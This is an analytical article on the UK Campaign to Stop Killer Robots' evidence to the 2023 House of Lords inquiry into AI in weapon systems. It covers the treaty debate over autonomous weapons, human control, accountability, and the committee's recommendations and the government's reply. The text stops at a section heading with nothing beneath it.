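# The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems

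## The 2023 Lords inquiry and the campaign that gave evidence

In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, spent ten months examining the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the UK Campaign), a coalition of British NGOs, sent it written evidence. The coalition wanted Britain to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, which diplomats call a "legally binding instrument", but the government opposed one. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, and the government replied on 21 February 2024.

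### Autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a warship's crew may expect an attack by hypersonic missiles, which may arrive faster than any sailor can react. The crew therefore switches on a defensive system beforehand, and the system detects each incoming missile and fires at it without anyone choosing that particular target. The example comes from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence policy paper on military AI that the committee would spend much of its time on.

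In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted for the NGO Article 36, Elizabeth Minor (2023) described how these weapons apply force in three steps. Sensors gather information, a computer calculates whether it matches a "target profile", and the weapon applies force if it does. A target profile is an encoded approximation of an intended target, such as a tank, so it will also fit some objects that nobody meant to attack.

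Weapons with some of these features have been in service for decades. In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, Peter Burt of the NGO Drone Wars UK points to automated air defence, where the operator has moved from controlling the system to supervising it. His list of failures includes the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and two attacks by Patriot batteries on friendly aircraft in 2003. Burt acknowledges that these systems are not completely autonomous and that a human was nominally in command.

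States and NGOs disagree about how to define autonomous weapons. A paper that the United States, the UK and four other countries submitted to UN talks in 2023 covered only weapons that use "lethal force". Minor objected that any weapon can kill, so lethality cannot distinguish one type of weapon from another. The Lords committee asked more broadly about systems that act "with little to no human intervention", as Army Technology reported. The UK had no operative definition. A broad definition would bring weapons already in service under any new treaty, while a narrow one might cover almost no existing weapons.

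International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever weapon is used. The Ministry of Defence names four core principles. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity limits force to what is needed for a legitimate military purpose, and humanity forbids causing more suffering than that purpose requires. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also conduct a weapons review under its Article 36, checking whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The NGO Article 36 is named after this provision.

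Distinction and proportionality require a judgement about a particular place at a particular time. A commander who activates an AWS makes that judgement in advance, possibly without knowing exactly where, when or at what the weapon will fire. The UK Campaign and the government disagree mostly about how much the commander has to know.

### The UK Campaign

Five organisations signed *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021) as the campaign's steering committee: Article 36, Drone Wars UK, Amnesty International UK, the UK branch of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF UK), and the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK). UNA-UK provides the campaign's coordinator and says it has worked on the subject since 2013.

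The UK Campaign is the British counterpart of a global coalition, Stop Killer Robots, and the two overlap heavily. Drone Wars UK was a founding member of both. Article 36 sat on both steering committees, and in 2023 its managing director, Richard Moyes, was coordinating the global coalition. Moyes was also on the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, so the campaigners had some access to the ministry. However, the panel was only advisory, and the ministry stated that the panel had taken no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

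The letter went to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, on 3 December 2021. Its signatories asked the UK to support a treaty that would prohibit weapons able to target people autonomously and guarantee "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The campaign uses that phrase to mean that people understand a weapon and can limit where, when and against what it uses force. The signatories also welcomed a "productive relationship" with officials.

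That summer, the UK Campaign had set up an informal cross-party group in parliament. Joining did not commit members to a policy. The Campaign sent them briefings and invited them to events. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* names ten of them, from the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, along with the Bishop of Oxford and an unaffiliated peer.

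Some members went further than attending events. In November 2021 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI, spoke in the Lords for a binding treaty. That month, according to Computer Weekly, the defence minister Baroness Goldie replied that the UK and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument". Lord Browne, a former Labour Defence Secretary, tabled an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have required the government to review the implications of AI in weapons for British forces, but he later withdrew it. UNA-UK's *UK Stop Killer Robots* gives the campaign's own count of more than 20 parliamentary questions and 10 oral interventions over about two years. Ministers had to explain themselves more often, but they did not change their position on a treaty.

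### British policy as the inquiry opened

The UK government set out its position in two documents in June 2022. In one, the Defence AI Strategy, it called IHL "the most appropriate way of regulating new means and methods of warfare". It reasoned that IHL deals with the effects of weapons rather than the nature of any technology, so a new technology does not create a gap in the law. The government was open to codes of conduct, positive obligations and new reporting or verification mechanisms.

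The companion paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, required weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement", the standard at the centre of the rest of the debate. The Ministry of Defence said this could mean a person supervising in real time or setting the system's operating limits beforehand. The warship's missile defence system would meet the standard in the second way. The degree of involvement each weapon needed was to be decided case by case. An annex stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and that a weapon without appropriate human involvement could not comply with IHL.

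The government still rejected a treaty. Later that summer, in reply to a written question from the Bishop of Oxford, it repeated that IHL already provided a framework. It added that, since states had not agreed on definitions, a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems" and would get in the way of legitimate research. The campaign responded, in UNA-UK's analysis, that the purpose of treaty negotiations is to agree on definitions.

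The campaign's first reaction to the new policy, in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, was mixed. It welcomed the recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable, and that ethics as well as law should help decide which. It also welcomed the end of an older British definition, under which a fully autonomous weapon had to understand "higher level command intent", because that definition had made the whole problem seem far in the future. But the campaign complained that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". The policy did not require limits on how long or over what area a weapon operates, or require users to understand its target profiles. The government also did not indicate whether a machine may automatically fire on human beings.

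The complaint about vagueness is fair, because the ministry offered only an example and two general forms of control, which don't allow an outsider to judge whether human involvement in a particular weapon is enough. But the two standards are closer than their wording suggests. The campaign accepts that people can exercise control in advance, by restricting a system's targets and its time and area of operation, and Minor considered "meaningful human control" similar in meaning to what the government's phrase ought to mean. The campaign wanted the restrictions written down, preferably in a treaty.

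### How the committee came about and what it could do

The House of Lords sets up special inquiry committees to investigate one current issue and, as the UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains, they finish within a year. According to the UK Parliament's *Lords select committees*, a committee invites written evidence from anyone interested, questions witnesses in public, agrees a report in private and publishes it with recommendations. The government must reply in writing, and has undertaken to do so within two months where possible, but it does not have to do what the committee recommends.

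Repeated pressure may lead the government to change its position after a refusal, though in an earlier case the change took years and was only partial. In 2018 the Lords committee on AI recommended that the UK bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with those of other countries, but the government did not take this up. The Liaison Committee, which advises the House on setting up new committees, later repeated the recommendation, and the government then adopted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated" systems. In late 2022, however, the Ministry of Defence still had no operative definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

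The inquiry began with the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022). Peers had submitted 20 proposals for special inquiries, and on 7 December 2022 the committee recommended four, including Lord Clement-Jones's on AI in weapon systems. The others concerned primary care, secondary education and horticulture. The selection criteria included making good use of peers' expertise and covering policy that crosses departmental boundaries. The committee suggested that the inquiry examine whether the 2022 policy was a sufficient safeguard, whether IHL was sufficient, and what stood in the way of international agreement. It also noted the UK Campaign's main criticism, that the government had not explained how it would determine "context-appropriate human involvement". According to UNA-UK, no committee of either House had previously concentrated on military AI.

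The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023, with a deadline of the end of November. Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023), on the first hearing, names the chair as Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher (a peer outside the parties) and former Clerk of the House of Commons. The House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 27 April lists thirteen members present: the chair, Lords Browne, Clement-Jones, Fairfax, Grocott, Hamilton, Houghton, Mitchell and Sarfraz, Baronesses Anderson, Doocey and Hodgson, and the Bishop of Coventry.

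Readers could suspect the committee of bias in either direction. Lord Browne, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Hodgson had all belonged to the UK Campaign's parliamentary group, and the inquiry was Lord Clement-Jones's idea. But Drone Wars UK thought that the members came entirely from the core of the political and military establishment and were never remotely likely to oppose new AI weapons outright. Three of the thirteen members could make sure that the campaign's questions came up, but they could not write the report alone.

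The call for evidence came out on 6 March, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*, and closed on 10 April. In the article announcing it, PoliticsHome's *We are calling for evidence*, the committee already described the government's policy as "somewhat sparse". It put six questions, here in shortened form:

1. What is an AWS, and should the UK adopt an operative definition?
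2. What risks, benefits and ethical concerns do AWS bring, and how would they change armed forces and combat?
3. What safeguards would make them safe, reliable and accountable?
4. Is existing IHL sufficient, and if not, what should be added?
5. Are the Defence AI Strategy and *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* good enough guides, and how does UK policy compare with that of other countries?
6. Are the existing rules on AI and weapons sufficient, what reforms do they need, and what are the barriers?

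The committee received nearly 70 written submissions and heard 35 witnesses in person. The UK Campaign sent a joint submission, and Article 36 and Drone Wars UK also sent their own. Witnesses from the campaign's side included Verity Coyle of Amnesty, who appeared in April, and Richard Moyes, who appeared in June. Another was the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose International Committee for Robot Arms Control was a founding member of the global coalition. He told the committee that ten years of campaigning at the UN had been "very depressing". These witnesses agreed that a treaty was needed, but their individual remarks do not necessarily represent the UK Campaign's position.

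James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, gave evidence on 7 September 2023 alongside a general and a senior official (House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). It was the only session with a member of the government. In *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, Article 36 took the choice of a procurement minister, rather than a more senior Secretary of State, as a sign that the government saw the subject as a matter of buying equipment.

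### The treaty debate in 2023

By then, states had been discussing autonomous weapons for a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework in Geneva. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had handled the discussions since 2017. In 2019 states adopted 11 guiding principles, which were not legally binding. They had still not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons.

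The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block progress. Article 36 wrote that Russia had done so in recent years, allowing little more than a few days of further talks each year. Minor expected other states that had invested in autonomous weapons to block progress too. Computer Weekly's *Lords Committee to investigate use of AI-powered weapons systems* quoted a German research institute's finding that differences of substance had ruled out quick agreement even before the invasion of Ukraine.

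The UK nevertheless kept the CCW as its main forum. The Ministry of Defence argued that international rules work only if the process includes "all key actors". This is a serious argument, because a treaty without the leading military powers would not bind the countries most likely to build these weapons. But requiring their participation also gives those powers a veto.

Meanwhile, support for a treaty was growing. In its letter of December 2021, the campaign counted 69 states in favour. In April 2023 Burt counted 87, including China and Iran, with 11 opposed and 36 undeclared, and by September Article 36 put the figure at over 90. These counts are based on public statements, and speaking in favour of a treaty does not mean a state has agreed to any particular text.

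Campaigners were looking to the UN General Assembly, which includes every member state and decides by majority. In October 2022, 70 states, including the UK and the United States, delivered a joint statement there calling for internationally agreed rules on autonomous weapons. Britain could sign because the statement did not specify whether those rules should take the form of a treaty. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General urged states to negotiate a treaty by 2026. By the time Cartlidge appeared before the committee that September, a group of states led by Austria was drafting a General Assembly resolution for the autumn.

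## The campaign's case for a treaty

The UK Campaign's joint submission to the inquiry recommended that the government take part in "any and all international processes and fora" on regulating autonomous weapons. Article 36 quoted only that line when it pressed the minister in September 2023. The line concerns where states should discuss regulation, and the reasons for wanting a treaty are in other documents. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) outlined a treaty in a submission to the government's review of foreign and defence policy, and it asked for one again in its December 2021 letter to Ben Wallace. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 and Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK made the case for a treaty to the Lords in April 2023.

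Five people linked to the campaign also answered questions from the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee. Verity Coyle, a senior campaigner at Amnesty's international secretariat, spoke for Amnesty. Richard Moyes spoke for Article 36 and the global coalition, and Noel Sharkey spoke as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Laura Nolan was a software engineer who had left Google over Project Maven, a US military AI project. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* called her a member of Stop Killer Robots, though she told the committee only that she had worked with it a lot. Taniel Yusef appeared as a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but was also the UK Campaign's coordinator for technology developers. The coalition had warned in 2020 that its members might not endorse every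 point made in its name, and in 2023 they differed on some.

### What the treaty would contain

The treaty would cover every weapon that uses sensors to determine where and when to apply force. It would ban those that target people and those that nobody can meaningfully control. Users of the rest would have a duty to keep them under human control. Campaigners describe this as a two-part model of prohibitions and regulations.

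Such a weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile. For a missile defence system, the profile may be the radar signature of an incoming missile. For some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, it is the radar signal of an air defence site. Sharkey pointed out that such a munition treats any radar it detects as part of an anti-aircraft installation, when the radar could be on a hospital roof. If the munition struck the hospital, it would not have malfunctioned, because the signal matched the profile. A user therefore has to know what else in the area fits the profile, as well as what the designer intended it to match.

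This definition does not require AI. It covers anti-personnel mines, as Nolan agreed when the chair suggested it. She advised against building policy on the term "artificial intelligence" because its meaning had changed during her career. Moyes likewise wanted the treaty to set rules about what a human user must be able to do, without mentioning particular computing methods, so that new technology would not make the treaty obsolete.

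Minor worded the ban on targeting people to cover systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which is close to the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Moyes gave the example of the sentry guns on the Korean border, which can target people autonomously, although he said nobody currently uses them that way. The ban on uncontrollable weapons would cover systems that users cannot adequately understand or whose area and duration of operation they cannot sufficiently limit. Moyes's example was a weapon that keeps learning its target profile after activation.

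For the weapons that remain legal, the best guide to what the duties might involve is a list of statements that Minor wanted the government to accept or reject. In shortened form, they are:

- Users are fully responsible for verifying the risk to civilians.
- Nobody should use a weapon whose profile fits both civilian and military objects where the two are intermingled.
- Users must limit the area and duration of the weapon's search enough to meet their legal obligations.
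- The weapon must operate soon enough after the user's legal judgement for that judgement still to fit the circumstances.
- Users set the number of times the weapon may apply force in one attack.
- Users understand the type of force the weapon will produce.

A military lawyer could check a planned attack against this list, but it sets no numerical limits. The acceptable duration and area would depend on the target and its surroundings, so the campaign's standard, like the government's, would leave a lot to case-by-case judgement.

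The campaign's members disagreed about machine learning. Burt wanted to ban any autonomous weapon whose target profile comes from machine learning, because he did not think humans could effectively control it. Minor asked the government whether users might rely on a profile built by a neural network without knowing which physical features it picks out. Moyes objected to weapons that keep learning in the field, but he told the committee that he was not asking for all AI to be removed from weapons. Since modern image recognition relies on machine learning, Burt's rule would prohibit almost any autonomous weapon that recognises its targets from images, while Moyes's might permit one with a fixed profile if its users understood it well enough.

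The campaigners agreed on the word "control". In a November 2020 letter, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) welcomed the government's recognition that human control was central to the international talks. In the campaign's letter to Wallace a year later, the signatories were "alarmed" that ministers now promised only context-appropriate involvement, and asked whether a human would always be in the loop. Coyle told the committee that the government's general idea was good but "involvement" was the wrong word. Yusef asked who would decide what was appropriate, how they would measure it and who would verify it.

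### The weapons the Lords asked about

Committee members kept asking for real examples. In April Lord Grocott asked for an example of a killer robot in operation. Coyle said the closest was the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone with autonomous functions that its users can switch on and off. In June Lord Grocott asked Moyes to name an existing piece of equipment that he would ban. Moyes was not sure that any weapon was yet straightforwardly beyond meaningful control, but he placed the HAROP, a loitering munition that can search an area for a long time, on the boundary of what was acceptable.

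The bans would therefore be mostly pre-emptive. Moyes considered this an advantage, because states find it easier not to adopt a weapon than to give one up after investing in it. But it also meant the campaign had few actual cases to show a committee tired of hypothetical ones.

Lord Hamilton asked Coyle whether she would scrap Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends Royal Navy ships against missiles and aircraft. She replied that the treaty would ban systems that target human beings, and he pointed out that an attacking aircraft has a human being in it. When the chair concluded that she would ban Phalanx, she answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes." Later in the session she said that she had misspoken and that the treaty would regulate Phalanx rather than ban it, because it works within defined limits of time and space, its crew can switch it off and it does not learn. Moyes also accepted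 existing missile defences, and Nolan said the campaign was not asking anyone to get rid of them.

Coyle's correction dealt with the ship but not the pilot. Nolan came closer to an answer when she said the main question was whether weapons should be able to use humans as target profiles. By that test, Phalanx is permissible because it looks for a fast-moving object, not a person. The same test would also let an autonomous weapon kill a tank crew by recognising their tank. The proposed ban is narrower than the campaign's name suggests, and the name caused some confusion. Lord Hamilton asked in June whether Stop Killer Robots, like the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, wanted Britain to disarm unilaterally. Nolan and Yusef both said no. He replied that he had thought the name "meant what it said on the tin", and dropped his next question.

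### Legal judgement and prediction

The campaign's main legal argument starts from the premise that international humanitarian law places its obligations on people, so a commander who activates an autonomous weapon system must make the required judgements in advance. According to Minor, the commander's understanding becomes more "diluted" as the weapon searches for longer, covers a wider area or uses a more complex target profile. The campaign therefore argues that the law should limit all three.

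This argument would not hold if the machine could make the legal judgement itself. On 29 June Lord Browne asked whether anyone could train an algorithm to make decisions about proportionality, and wanted a technical rather than a philosophical answer. Nolan said that it was impossible, because proportionality requires an estimate of an attack's military value, which depends on the wider strategy, and a weapon in the field has only its sensor data. Yusef also said no. She explained that an image classifier assigns patterns of pixels to categories, and can label a cat as a dog even when its arithmetic is correct. She feared that after an attack on civilians, the weapon's records would show that it had correctly calculated its target to be a military base.

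Nolan's answer is the stronger of the two. Developers can reduce a classifier's error rate, and humans also make errors, but even perfect recognition of a tank would not establish the value of destroying it. However, a commander can estimate that value beforehand if the attack is narrow enough, as the crew of a ship under missile attack does. Nolan's argument therefore supports limits on time, area and targets better than it supports a general ban.

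Sharkey worried that battlefields produce situations that no one has trained a system for. He told the story of US marines in Afghanistan who had cornered a group of insurgents and were about to shoot when they noticed the men were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their weapons and let them pass. Sharkey said an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all, and if its designers had trained it to spare people with coffins, every insurgent would carry one. When Lord Clement-Jones reported that an earlier witness had called AI "simply applied statistics", Sharkey did not disagree. He was worried about pattern recognition learned from examples because nobody could guarantee that it would comply with the law in a new situation. Nobody can guarantee that of soldiers either, so his stronger point is that an enemy will learn what the weapon responds to and exploit it.

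Lord Houghton, a former professional soldier, complained that the committee wanted to make progress while witnesses added complexity. He proposed a cautious approach in which Britain would field no weapon whose behaviour commanders could not understand and predict, and would keep every system under meaningful human control, but could delegate more as the technology improved. Nolan was willing to discuss this. She would use autonomy only where it brought a real advantage, there was no alternative and the risks were manageable. She warned him against drawing too many lessons from missile defence, whose operators are usually beside the weapon and "can look out the window".

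Lord Houghton's two conditions are close to the campaign's own, and the remaining difference is who enforces them. He described a policy that Britain would apply to itself, whereas Yusef argued that guidelines without a treaty "act on trust".

### Operators who trust the machine

Keeping a person in charge does not solve the problem if that person simply accepts what the computer suggests, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Nolan admitted that she had done this herself the week before the hearing, when she introduced a bug into her own code by accepting a bad suggestion from ChatGPT. She said that researchers did not know how to eliminate the bias, and that people are especially poor at supervising machines that are usually right, because the work is boring.

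She also described a training exercise in which a navy pilot selected a dummy missile and pressed the trigger. A simple automatic system in the aircraft detected that something was blocking the firing tube and switched to another, which held a live missile. The system used nothing like modern AI and could not detect that this was an exercise. Both the pilot and the system had done what they were supposed to do.

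Burt attributed the air defence accidents on his list to the systems' speed, the complexity of their tasks and their demands on operators, which had made human control "increasingly meaningless". This evidence counts against relying on a supervisor to stop a bad attack, one of the two forms of human involvement that the Ministry of Defence accepts. It is also a problem for the campaign, because a treaty that required a human to approve every attack could achieve little if the human always said yes. Minor's duties partly avoid this problem, because most of them apply before anyone activates the weapon.

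### Who answers for an unlawful attack

In 2020 the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots argued that, without effective human control, it would be unclear whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the machine was accountable for an unlawful killing, and victims might get no justice. Lord Houghton gave the usual military answer, that legal responsibility stays with whoever delegated authority to the weapon.

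By 2023 the campaigners were making a more careful version of the argument. Minor warned against implying that a weapon could hold any responsibility, and Moyes agreed that the human user is accountable. They worried that the user might be unable to predict what the weapon would do. Nolan raised this problem with the six-country paper that Britain had backed at the UN talks. The paper required commanders to anticipate whether an attack's collateral damage would be excessive, even though the weapon would choose the exact target, time and place. She called this impossible.

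The later version is more persuasive, because a state can always name a responsible officer in its rules. A court would still have to decide whether to punish that officer for harm they could not have foreseen. If the court did not punish the officer, the victims would be in the position the campaign described in 2020.

### Why people are a separate case

The campaign wants to ban anti-personnel weapons on moral grounds, even if they are predictable enough to satisfy the arguments about control. The UK campaign's 2021 letter describes reducing people to objects for machines to sense and kill as "a fundamental digital dehumanisation". Moyes explained that this objection rests on the premise that a human being should engage with the decision before anyone uses force against a specific person. A match between sensor data and a profile does not meet that requirement, however accurate it is, so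 better technology would not remove the objection.

Campaigners also gave practical reasons. Moyes said that whether someone is a lawful target depends on context, not physical characteristics, and that even carrying a gun does not automatically make a person one. A profile built from data might treat skin colour, age or sex as a sign of being a combatant. Yusef said that people are also technically harder to recognise than large metal objects. Coyle thought that weapons designed for armies would reach police forces, and that even a non-lethal swarm that immobilised people could violate their rights.

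Lord Hamilton asked Moyes whether he would still ban autonomous sentry guns on the Korean border if North Korea developed identical ones. Moyes said, "Yes, I think so." He conceded that such guns would have military uses, but said that anti-personnel mines did too, and that both left civilians with the burden of keeping out of the way. Lord Sarfraz then suggested that AI could produce a smarter, safer landmine. Moyes replied that states negotiating the mine ban had rejected proposals to make mines acceptable with added technology.

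An obvious objection is that artillery shells also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. The gunner at least chooses the place and time, but that is a point about control, and the campaign did not fully explain in its evidence why dignity requires more. Moyes told the Bishop of Coventry that rules on understanding and limiting a weapon could be seen as spelling out what the law already implied, while the anti-personnel ban was more of a precaution based on what kind of society people want, so someone could accept the rules and still reject the ban.

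### Why a treaty, and why soon

Sharkey called it "extremely blinkered" to rely on Britain's own good behaviour instead of a treaty, because British restraint would not stop less responsible states. Minor argued that without new law, the first users, including Britain's adversaries, will set the norm by their practice, and competition for military advantage will lower it. Burt thought that some states would deliberately weaken the norm in this way. He pointed to governments that had stretched the law to justify targeted killings by drone, and quoted a former head of the Israeli military's international law division, who said that a forbidden act becomes permissible if enough countries do it.

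Committee members doubted that a treaty would work. Lord Fairfax mentioned the many alleged war crimes in Ukraine, and Lord Hamilton saw little point in new law without China, Russia and the United States. Coyle answered that no international rule is universally obeyed, but that the conventions on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions had stigmatised those weapons and changed behaviour. She had worked on the Arms Trade Treaty for nearly ten years. She said Britain was reluctant at first but became a strong advocate, partly because parliamentary committees pressed for it. The chair picked out the words "nearly 10 years", having just contrasted the speed of the technology with the slowness of regulation.

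Lord Sarfraz asked about domestic regulation and whether Britain might "regulate ourselves out of business". Moyes wanted international law to come first, because it would be hard to legislate nationally without knowing what a treaty would require. Burt did not want to wait, and proposed a British AI Act with no military exemption, an independent regulator with powers over the armed forces, tighter export controls and a "digital Hippocratic oath" for computer scientists. He expected the government and the technology industry to oppose all of it.

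The campaigners' own evidence suggests that a treaty on killer robots would be harder to verify than the landmine ban they cite as a precedent. An inspector can identify a landmine by looking at it. Coyle's closest example of a killer robot was a drone with autonomous functions that users can turn on and off, and Burt warned that a technical upgrade could remove the need for human approval from weapons already in use. A treaty might therefore allow one drone and prohibit a physically identical one because of its software. Coyle said that a treaty could set up systems for monitoring and sharing information, but she did not explain how anyone would check a setting inside another country's weapon.

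## The committee's recommendations and the government's reply

The committee agreed with the UK Campaign that Britain should work faster towards international rules on autonomous weapons, but it did not commit itself to a treaty. Its report contained 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations, which the government answered in groups in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The table covers the ones most relevant to the campaign's case. "Deflected" means the government neither met the request nor openly refused it.

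| Subject (number) | The committee's request | Closeness to the campaign | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| International rules (25) | Swift agreement on an "effective international instrument" | Partial: no choice between a treaty and non-binding measures | Deflected |
| Definition (4, 5) | Official definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Close, apart from the restriction to lethal force | Refused |
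| Human control (11, 24) | Meaningful human control in every AI-enabled AWS | Close in wording, but without specific limits | Accepted, on the government's own reading |
| Weapons reviews (22) | Proof to Parliament that reviews work, even for weapons that keep learning | Weaker: Moyes wanted to ban some of these weapons | Deflected |
| Nuclear command (19) | International ban on AI in nuclear command systems | Not part of the campaign's treaty | Deflected, with a narrower pledge |
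| Ethics panel (32, 33) | Publication of its papers and a wider remit | Close to the demands of Drone Wars UK | Mostly accepted on publication; remit left unchanged |

### An international instrument

In Recommendation 25, the committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument on lethal AWS". It wanted states to agree on what makes a weapon compliant with international humanitarian law, and to prohibit systems that do not comply. It also wanted Britain to lead the effort.

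Diplomats use "instrument" for both treaties and non-binding documents. In its own summary of the report, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee wrote that the result could be a treaty or non-binding measures clarifying how existing law applies, and that "each approach has its advocates". Drone Wars UK therefore overstated the committee's view when it described "an unequivocal position in support of an international treaty". The call to prohibit non-compliant systems suggests binding rules, but states already may not use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, so a prohibition limited to such weapons might only restate the law. None of the 36 conclusions and recommendations proposes the campaign's ban on weapons that target people.

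The committee was closer to the campaign's position on where states should negotiate. Minor had asked the government not to be "dogmatic" about the forum. According to Drone Wars UK, the committee found it "surprising" that the government wanted to keep the discussion in the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, when a year of talks there had produced "no substantive results".

The government neither accepted nor rejected recommendation 25. It repeated that IHL was an effective framework and that the GGE was the best forum, then listed three of its own initiatives. In March 2023 it had co-sponsored the six-country draft articles on autonomous weapons. In May it had joined 51 other states in a statement acknowledging that IHL automatically prohibits some weapons. Most recently it had agreed to a new mandate for the GGE to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2025 "without prejudging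 its nature". All three came before the committee reported, so none was a response to it. Like the recommendation, the mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding, which allowed the government to present itself as already doing what the committee asked. It took until April 2024 for a defence minister to state, as Computer Weekly reported, that the government did not support the recommendation.

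### The dispute over a definition

The committee thought Britain could not make sensible policy on autonomous weapons, or take a full part in international talks, without defining them. It proposed defining fully autonomous systems as those that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further input from an operator. Partially autonomous systems would be those with "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions" such as identification or interception. The committee did not propose banning either category.

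The government had already endorsed the committee's wording for fully autonomous systems, as one of the six countries behind the draft articles that Minor quoted in her evidence. From "once activated" onwards, the articles' definition is identical to the committee's. Minor thought its scope was about right, except for the word "lethal", which the committee kept.

Noam Lubell, a professor of international law, did not think a definition was the place to start. In oral evidence published by UK Parliament, he told the committee he would rather have principles and rules that apply to any system, however people define it. He said some of the dangers arise before the weapon itself is involved, for example when software identifies objects as possible targets. Christian Enemark, another academic witness, regarded Britain as "a bit of an international outlier" on the question of definition and sensed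 that officials were uncomfortable with the term "autonomous weapons systems" altogether, according to UK Parliament.

The government refused to adopt any official definition "at this time". It said there was a "strong tendency" in the debate to treat an official definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument banning certain weapons. The Ministry of Defence called this a threat to British defence interests, at the worst possible time given Russia's war in Ukraine. It did not accuse the committee of wanting a ban.

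The government's second objection, which is stronger, is that the proposed definitions describe what a system could do at one point in its life, whatever controls its users apply. A ban based on them could therefore cover a weapon whose operators never let it act autonomously, such as a Kargu-2 drone with its autonomous functions switched off. But this is an argument against a crude ban rather than against a definition. The campaign's proposed treaty, for example, would cover Phalanx without banning it.

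The refusal is also hard to reconcile with the draft articles, which the government cited as an achievement a few pages later in the same reply. Perhaps officials distinguished a definition attached to articles based on existing law from a free-standing one that others could use for any purpose. Even so, any state could already quote a British-backed definition from the articles.

A definition might have caused more trouble at home. The ministry had stated in 2022 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Under the committee's wording, Parliament could have asked whether a ship's missile defence system counts as one once its crew has switched it on. In the April 2024 debate on the report, one peer argued that the lack of a definition allowed ministers to make such assurances (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The Conservative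 Earl Attlee was "relaxed" about the government's refusal to adopt one because a definition might miss unexpected developments.

Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* summarised the government's case as a claim that a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to Russian military action, and asked, "Really?" That is a little unfair, because the government's fear was that a treaty would restrict Britain while Russia ignored it. But Drone Wars UK was right that the government refused to adopt a definition mainly because it opposed a treaty, as the government itself said.

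### Meaningful control through appropriate involvement

The committee used the campaign's language on human control. In Recommendation 24, it asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control" in all the AI-enabled AWS the government deploys, so that someone would clearly be accountable for their use. In Recommendation 11, it asked for human control at every stage from design to deployment, particularly when a system selects and attacks targets. In its reply, the government combined the campaign's phrase with its own, promising "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement".

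This combination left the government's own test in place. According to the Ministry of Defence, human involvement occurs wherever qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit a system, even if they work far from whoever deploys it. An engineer who restricts a weapon's software would count, and so would a commander who sets its search area. The campaign's standard depends on the commander, and the engineer's work cannot satisfy it.

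As an example of how context matters, the government said that an engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. The campaigners would probably agree, since Minor's proposed duties follow the same logic. But neither the government nor the committee set a minimum level of control for any kind of weapon. The committee called the concept difficult to define and listed factors to consider, including how transparent the system is, how well its operators are trained, and where and for how long they use it. The campaign wanted those factors turned into legal duties, which the committee did little to support.

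The committee and the government agreed most clearly on training. In Recommendation 12, the committee asked that operators understand a system well enough to have the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary". The government agreed, adding only that operators need not know as much as a software engineer. It was already considering licences for military AI operators, with regular recertification. Training might help with the automation bias that Nolan had described to the committee.

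Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubted that human involvement would make much difference under pressure. In Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI*, she predicted "serial acceptances of targets without much scrutiny", because the appeal of AI targeting is its speed. She had in mind Israel's use of Habsora, a machine-learning system that suggests bombing targets in Gaza. People approve the targets, so Habsora is not an AWS, but her criticism applies to any standard that a human can meet by approving what a computer proposes.

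### Weapons that change and nuclear command

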